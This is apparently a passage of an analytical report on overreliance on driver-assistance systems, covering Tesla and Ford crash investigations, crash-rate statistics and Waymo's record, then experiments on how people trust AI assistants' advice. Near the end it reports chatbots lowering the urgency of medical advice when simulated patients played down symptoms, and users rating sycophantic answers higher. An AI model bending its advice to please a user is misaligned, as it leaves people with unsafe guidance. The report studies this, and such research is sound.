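NHTSA had good evidence about the design but much less about what drivers expected, which it inferred from the way the system worked, its name and the drivers' behaviour. The NTSB gives a somewhat different account, in which drivers can know a system's limits but still learn from experience that it handles, say, a straight road with little traffic, and so stop watching there. Their expectations may be right nearly every time. If the NTSB is right, telling drivers about the limits would do little to close the gap between what they expect and what the system can do.

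On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the US. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might in certain circumstances not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on.

When NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked. A fall in escalated warnings after the recall would be poor evidence that the remedy worked, since drivers in the month-long Tesla study had learned to satisfy reminders without paying more attention. Better evidence would be a fall in frontal crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, or video showing that drivers looked at the road more.

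### The San Antonio crash

Ford's BlueCruise used a camera to watch the driver's eyes and allowed hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, two features that the NTSB had urged other manufacturers to adopt. Two fatal crashes within eight days in 2024 showed that a driver could still stop paying attention with both features in place.

In San Antonio, the Honda was stationary in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway. An approaching driver had a clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph. Investigators found that at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford noticed the Honda, quickly changed lanes and saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, by her own estimates.

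The Ford's driver monitoring system had already alerted its driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds. He evidently looked up both times, since neither alert escalated. In the last five seconds, the camera recorded this sequence:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
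| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

Together with the two alerts, this means that he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds. (The NTSB places these 14 seconds within the last 30, but the driver had started looking away five seconds or more before the alert at 29 seconds.)

The driver's last three glances at the screen each lasted less than two seconds, the limit that NHTSA recommends for a single glance at a built-in device. A system that judged each glance separately would not have flagged them. The pattern was dangerous because the driver's glances at the road lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, too short to recognise a stopped car and react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard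 after looking back.

Each of those brief looks restarted Ford's five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 540 feet between glances. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires a two-second look at the road to reset its count of repeated glances away. The San Antonio driver's last three looks were all shorter than that.

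The car also had automatic emergency braking, which is separate from the cruise control that did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The emergency braking was switched on but never triggered the brakes. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark.

So the safeguards were not independent. High speed disabled one response and weakened another, darkness made detection harder, and light traffic gave the driver little reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people viewed road scenes briefly and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one. As in the earlier example of the tired driver at night, multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates would understate the risk on such a road.

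### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Ford using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had apparently broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help its driver. Both men died. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone. As in San Antonio, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

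The driver monitoring system alerted this driver 26 seconds before impact, but for the last five seconds it recorded her as looking continuously at the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence. A single image taken two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward, with what looks like a phone in her hand at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tested whether the driver-monitoring system could detect a driver looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. They seated a man in the same model of car, matched his position to that of the driver in the crash, and had him look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield. The camera was on the steering column facing the driver, so its view did not include the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The evidence for this limitation is stronger than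 the evidence that the driver in the crash was using her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, although they would not show app use.

The car's sensors also performed poorly. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. They then detected nothing ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when they detected a stationary vehicle with a confidence of zero. Emergency braking required a confidence of five, the top of the scale. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

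Overreliance is only one of several plausible causes. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though the test could not establish whether it was still affecting her. Her speed shortened the time she had to react. The clear view along the road was about 524 feet, which takes five seconds to cover at 71 mph and nearly eight at the speed limit. The car that swerved may have blocked some of that view, but the recorder held too little data to tell.

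The NTSB listed alcohol and distraction together in its probable cause, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The evidence for that attribution is thin. Investigators never interviewed the driver and could not determine how well she knew the system, yet the NTSB later says that unfamiliarity was not a factor. Impaired drivers also hit stopped cars when no automation is in use. According to NHTSA figures cited by the NTSB, 30% to 32% of US road deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment.

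BlueCruise may still have contributed, since it kept the car in its lane at 72 mph while she was apparently looking at a phone. Someone steering by hand would have had to look up more often or leave the lane. The NTSB also named Ford's design as a contributing factor, because BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the car's speed-limiting feature. Even with that feature on, Ford let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, so the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

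The San Antonio crash is a clearer case of overreliance. Police found no sign that the driver was intoxicated, he was only about 5 mph over the limit, and he knew the car. But the Honda driver's intoxication may also have contributed. His blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit, which might explain why he had stopped in the middle of a highway.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

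For most of the crashes described so far, the question is whether the drivers were paying attention. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility concerns whether even an attentive driver could tell that the system was no longer detecting its surroundings properly.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek reports covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that NHTSA must complete this step before pursuing a recall. The case now includes nine crashes and one death, and NHTSA was reviewing six more crashes for a possible connection.

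Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog and airborne dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla added software to detect when this happens and warn the driver. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2026) set out to assess whether the software does so early enough for the driver to respond. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the software detected the problem too late in all nine crashes. Tesla has since updated it, but according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of them.

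NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. This is a problem of temporal specificity, which is how well a person's trust follows changes in a system's capability. A driver who sees fog still can't tell how much of the road the software can no longer detect. If the car gives no warning, it is hard for the driver to avoid trusting the system as much as a minute earlier, even though it can now do less.

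Low sun that blinds a camera can also dazzle a driver looking in the same direction, raising both f and m in the joint risk formula. An early warning would then be more valuable, because the driver would need longer to take over.

The letter also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive but doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技, NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change the visibility alert from red to yellow and remove its sound. A silent yellow alert is easier to miss, though it may annoy drivers less if most alerts turn out to be harmless.

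### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving, this time over traffic violations. It covers 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by China's Xinhua news agency (新华社). In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. In other reports, cars changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Tesla did not immediately comment, but it updated the software that week.

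With these failures, the driver must be ready for the car to do something wrong as well as for it to fail to do something right. When a car fails to brake for a distant obstacle, the driver can watch the danger grow for several seconds, but when it pulls away from a red light, nothing is wrong until it moves, and the driver may then have only a second or two to stop it. The students in Skitka's study had to guard against both kinds of error in a flight aid, and they followed its wrong instructions more often than they missed events it failed to report.

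Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in November in which federal records listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. The published records are so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them, and the fact that a system was engaged does not prove that it caused the crash.

### The Benavides verdict

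Regulators can describe a crash as having several causes, but courts must divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

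In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) puts the award against Tesla at about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla maintained that the driver alone was at fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

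Tesla has a serious argument about what caused the crash, since a car can hardly be expected to slow down while its driver presses the accelerator. But a driver who thinks the car is in charge may be more willing to reach for a phone, and a company can foresee that. The jury's split of responsibility is compatible with both points. It applies only to this case and can't be read as an estimate that Autopilot causes a third of such crashes.

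The case is still in dispute. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply a limit set by Florida law.

### Selection and the missing denominator

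Investigators see only the failures that drivers did not catch in time, which makes some of their most striking figures less informative than they seem. For example, NHTSA found that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all, but drivers who braked in time mostly did not crash, so they never entered the data. One would expect a high share of late braking among frontal crashes with any system, including no automation.

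The invented figures below compare two groups of drivers whose cars fail equally often.

| | Careful drivers | Careless drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures needing the driver | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the driver misses | 1% | 20% |
| Crashes | 100 | 2,000 |
| Crashes with late or no braking | 82 | 1,640 |
| Late or no braking, as a share of crashes | 82% | 82% |

The careless drivers miss 20 times as many failures as the other group, but the two groups' braking records look identical. An investigator who had only the crash files could not tell which group the files came from.

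Showing that inattention raises the risk of a crash requires a comparison with trips that ended safely. Suppose drivers were looking away in 80% of crashes. If they normally look away 20% of the time, a crash is 16 times as likely per minute of looking away as per minute of watching the road. But if 80% is also their normal rate, the crash rate is the same whether or not they are looking away. Studies such as the month-long Volvo trial can measure how often drivers normally look away, although for other drivers and cars.

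The number of crashes doesn't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. The 211 frontal crashes would amount to one per 4.7 million miles if Teslas had covered a billion miles with Autopilot over the period, and one per 47 million if they had covered ten billion. Gaps in the cars' data and in federal crash reports make the 211 uncertain as well. NHTSA acknowledged that the true crash rate with Autopilot was uncertain. It based its finding of a defect on the repeated pattern of avoidable crashes, not on a simple comparison with other manufacturers.

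That is a defensible basis for a recall, because a regulator can identify a dangerous design without knowing how often it causes deaths. A single test showed that Ford's camera mistakes looking at a phone above the wheel for looking at the road. But judging whether drivers are safer with these systems than without them requires crash rates. In its July 2026 letter on Full Self-Driving, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each month since July 2024, broken down by Full Self-Driving, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate a rate for the nine crashes, but a more relevant rate would count only miles driven in glare, fog or dust.

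## Crash rates and insurance claims

Even if carmakers don't publish their mileage, researchers can study the crash rate of partial automation by comparing cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, did this in 2021 with insurance claims for Nissan Rogues and BMWs. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) then looked at police-reported crashes of the same models.

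### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

HLDI found that Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with warning and braking, and 25% with adaptive cruise control as well. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, did not reduce claims further. The larger reduction may not be due to the cruise control, since Cicchino found that BMWs with it also had better emergency braking, which combined radar with a camera and worked at higher speeds.

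Claims data don't record the type of road, so IIHS (2024) warned that low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on freeways. Cicchino therefore used police records from 17 states for 2013 to 2022 and included only crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, in which the car rear-ended another or drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

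The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash avoidance feature. For rear-end crashes, that feature was emergency braking; for lane departures, it was lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Crash type | Freeways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
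| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The BMW result is weak evidence either way, because drivers have the system on for only part of their mileage. If they use it for a share u of their miles, and it multiplies the crash rate by r while it is on, then the crash rate of equipped cars relative to the others is

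1 − u × (1 − r)

Cicchino cites a field test in which drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. At 20%, a system that halved crashes while on, or raised them by half, would change the overall crash rate by only 10%. The BMW figures are compatible with either a decrease or an increase of that size.

The Nissan figures for freeways suggest that ProPILOT Assist prevents about a quarter of these crashes. But the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another car. Even if the system prevented every rear-end crash while it was on (r = 0), a 43% reduction would require owners to use it for 43% of their slow-road miles. The low end of the confidence interval would still require 20%. So something else about these cars or their owners probably explains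 most of the slow-road difference, and it would affect their freeway crashes too.

Headlights may partly explain the gap. Rogues of those years came with poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and the gap in freeway lane departures was larger in the dark, at 43%. But IIHS found that better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so headlights can't explain the whole gap. People who pay extra for ProPILOT Assist may also drive differently.

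The system could still have a real benefit that these figures don't show, because Cicchino could not divide the mileage by road type. If owners with ProPILOT Assist do a larger share of their driving on freeways, their crash rates will look too low on slow roads and too high on freeways. Dividing the freeway rate ratio for rear-end crashes (0.74) by the slow-road ratio (0.57) is a rough way to remove differences between owners. The result, 1.3, would mean 30% more crashes with the system, but the margin of error runs from about 17% fewer to twice as many.

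These results support Cicchino's conclusion that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, went further and compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. That comparison is a little too strong, because the studies could have missed a moderate benefit or harm, and the cars had early versions of the systems.

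Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of crashes if drivers used it just on freeways. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes. A system used for half of all interstate miles could prevent at most about 3% of crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of them.

### Why emergency braking does better

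Automatic emergency braking reduces crashes. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and collision warning had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than Rogues without them. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* cites other IIHS studies in which similar systems halved rear-end crashes, and systems that recognise pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%. Drivers also tend to leave automatic braking on. It was on in 93% of more than 2,000 cars that arrived at dealerships in 2023.

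With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine catches some of their mistakes, which reverses the roles in partial automation. In the joint risk formula, f is then the rate of the driver's mistakes, and m is the share that the braking system fails to catch. Unlike with a human supervisor, m doesn't rise after a long period without danger.

Rear-end crashes fell by half with automatic emergency braking. That measured drop already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took because they had the system.

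### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between "major collisions", which are roughly crashes that set off an airbag or a similar one-use restraint. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the US figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD) and for manual driving with active safety features such as emergency braking. The other two figures come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

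| Vehicles | Miles per major collision | Compared with the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.5 million | 2.5 times as far |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million | 2.6 times as far |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 | 1.3 times as far |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,000 | n/a |

Teslas with FSD on travel about 8.3 times as far between major collisions as Tesla estimates the average US vehicle does. But manually driven Teslas with active safety travel 3.3 times as far as the average vehicle, so FSD can account for at most the remaining factor of 2.5.

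The US average is also a poor benchmark. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. A former NHTSA statistician examined an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes, and found that comparing airbag crashes on both sides reduced the figure to about three. If the same correction applies to the newer figures, 8.3 becomes about 2.8. Manually driven Teslas with active safety would then go about as far between crashes as the average US vehicle, even though the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8.

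Counting only crashes in which airbags deploy is reasonable if both sides of the comparison are counted that way, but it leaves out most crashes. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. For minor collisions, Tesla estimated the US average by assuming that other vehicles have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as its own manually driven cars.

A system can also look safe because of the roads it is used on. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, so a mile on other roads was about 3.2 times as likely to involve a crash. If a system had no effect on safety but drivers did 90% of their miles with it on interstates, its crash rate would still be less than half the average for all driving. This is a serious problem for Tesla's older figures on Autopilot, which is mainly for highways. Collision Repair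 Mag's *Self Assessment* reports one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it. Cicchino cites an analysis by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving and found a smaller gap.

The road mix doesn't explain all of FSD's advantage. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, compares FSD with manual driving on the same class of road in North America. FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety, depending on the road class. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may influence when drivers switch FSD on. Tesla describes the results in the submission as observational associations, whereas its public safety page calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

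Drivers also choose when to switch FSD off. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal rules require carmakers to report a crash if it was on within 30 seconds of impact. Suppose FSD and manual driving each lead to 100 crashes over the same distance, but in 30 of the FSD crashes the driver takes over more than five seconds before impact. Tesla would count 70 crashes for FSD and 130 for manual driving, so FSD would look nearly twice as safe.

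The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that none of Tesla's headline claims stand up to scrutiny. That seems right for the comparison with the US average. The comparison among Teslas is harder to dismiss, because drivers' choices about when to use FSD would have to affect crash rates a lot to explain a 2.5-fold difference. Tesla's figures can't rule that out, though. Making FSD unavailable on a random selection of trips would give much better evidence.

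Traffic researchers told Reuters that Tesla is really comparing average drivers with other average drivers who are using FSD. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than a person. The combined record of car and driver is still useful, because actual safety depends on both, but it doesn't show how safe the car would be with less supervision. In November 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text while using FSD. Tesla's figures can't support allowing this, because they come from drivers whom Tesla required to watch the road.

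### Why federal crash reports don't give a rate

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 automation or higher, but not how many miles their cars have driven. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026) quotes the agency as saying the figures are not adjusted for "any measure of exposure". NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare systems.

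The reports also don't cover every crash. Tesla receives crash data automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives the crash, and mostly when a device such as an airbag has deployed. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about this way. A violent impact is more likely to destroy the antenna, so the missing crashes may include some of the worst.

Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. If two companies' fleets each have 1,000 crashes, and one company learns of 90% of its crashes while the other learns of 10%, the first will report nine times as many. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports. That share could reflect better detection, more miles or more dangerous driving,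 and the reports don't show how much each contributes. However, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's automatic data did not fully explain the difference.

Tesla also redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, as well as the software version and whether the system was meant for that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. So even if Tesla published its mileage, outside researchers would struggle to decide which crashes to count.

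### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and its crash descriptions are detailed enough for researchers to sort the crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used both to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

The researchers had to count crashes the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Until 2025, driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. From federal reports covering July 2021 to December 2024, the researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents that weren't crashes, and those with a person driving. This left 736 crashes across all companies. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They counted doubtful cases as reportable,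 which left 159 crashes, 64 of them involving a Waymo with no driver.

The table compares these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
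| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the rate of 1.49 for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues say the study's main limitation is perhaps their subjective judgement of which crashes were reportable. That judgement would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes over its 50 million miles. For Waymo to have reached that number, the researchers would need to have wrongly rejected 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in only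 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable across all companies.

The injury figure needs more caution, because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to hurt. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome. If that share applied to all 64, there would have been about 29 such crashes, or 0.58 per million miles, which is still 61% below the human rate.

The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had none, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a sober and attentive driver may be closer to Waymo's record than the average suggests.

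Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones.

Both adjustments are reasonable, but the choice of benchmark greatly affects the result. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49 for somewhat different places and years. Comparing Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with the lower figure would give a reduction of 55% instead of 82%. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

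In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Harkey concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result may not hold on freeways, in new cities or for other companies. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but without its mileage nobody can calculate a comparable rate.

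Public feeling doesn't follow these records. Most Level 2 drivers surveyed by Nordhoff and colleagues felt safe, although nobody has convincingly shown that Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than emergency braking alone. Most Americans polled by YouGov would feel unsafe in a driverless car, despite Waymo's record. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, is quoted in Smart Cities Dive criticising a perceived lack of safety "that isn’t supported by data". That is a fair criticism of people who fear a Waymo in Phoenix. But most other driverless car companies publish little or no mileage data, so their passengers have no crash rate to justify either confidence or fear.

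## Experiments on how people judge the advice of AI assistants

People who ask an AI assistant for advice usually don't know how often it fails either, and they get less feedback than drivers do. A driver feels it at once when a car brakes late, but someone who asks about a rash or a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong, because wrong answers look much like right ones and people tend to ask about things they don't already know.

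Readers therefore have to judge an answer largely by how it is written. Fluency, length and a confident tone are reasonable clues that a person knows a subject, because someone who doesn't usually struggles to talk about it at length without hesitating. They are poorer clues with a language model, which can write fluently whether or not it is right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) considers it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly. Experimenters have tested the effects of length and tone.

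### Confidence in right and wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and language models can tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Participants did not see the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers.

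The table covers the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
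| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the participants did only slightly better than guessing, although the models held information that could have helped them.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence of overtrust, because the researchers had chosen questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Someone used to asking it easier questions would expect it to do better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, which in Lee and See's terms means their trust had poor resolution.

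In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some participants saw only a sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident when the model expressed more certainty or gave a longer explanation. Longer explanations raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't help people tell which answers were right. People scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

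Participants in the multiple-choice experiments then gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They mostly lacked expert knowledge, so deferring to the model was sensible even though they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

Wording that matched the model's own confidence narrowed the gap, but that confidence can itself be inaccurate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that more recent models were still overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

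### Medical advice for the public

People often ask AI assistants medical questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Among people who used AI this way, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on a telemedicine site. Four physicians checked GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a mix of answers without knowing their source.

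| Answers | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants may have been right to consider AI answers as valid as doctors', although the study's title presents this as a mistake. When six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand. Their clearer mistake was trusting GPT-3's less accurate answers almost as much as its more accurate ones. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an answer counted as low accuracy even if three of the four physicians who rated it said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said it was accurate. The participants were also only imagining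 themselves as patients.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, Bean and colleagues (2025) asked participants what might be wrong with the patient in a written scenario. Chatbots tested alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Some users left out details that the chatbot needed, and others missed a condition it had mentioned. A chatbot's accuracy when tested alone would therefore be a poor measure of how safe its users are.

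What users type can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test chatbots that advise people how urgently they need care. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as reduced movement of a baby in the womb. But when the simulated patient played down the symptoms without adding new information, the chatbots lowered the urgency of their advice. Real users may well find such a reply reassuring. *SIM-UT* cites work by Cheng and others showing that people rate sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings could reward the dangerous reply.

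### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, even though they know better than the public what a right answer looks like. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

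Explaining an AI model's predictions may not help clinicians much when the model is biased. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, advice from a deliberately biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

Those two studies used predictions about medical images, but a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested written advice from a language model. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.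 About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

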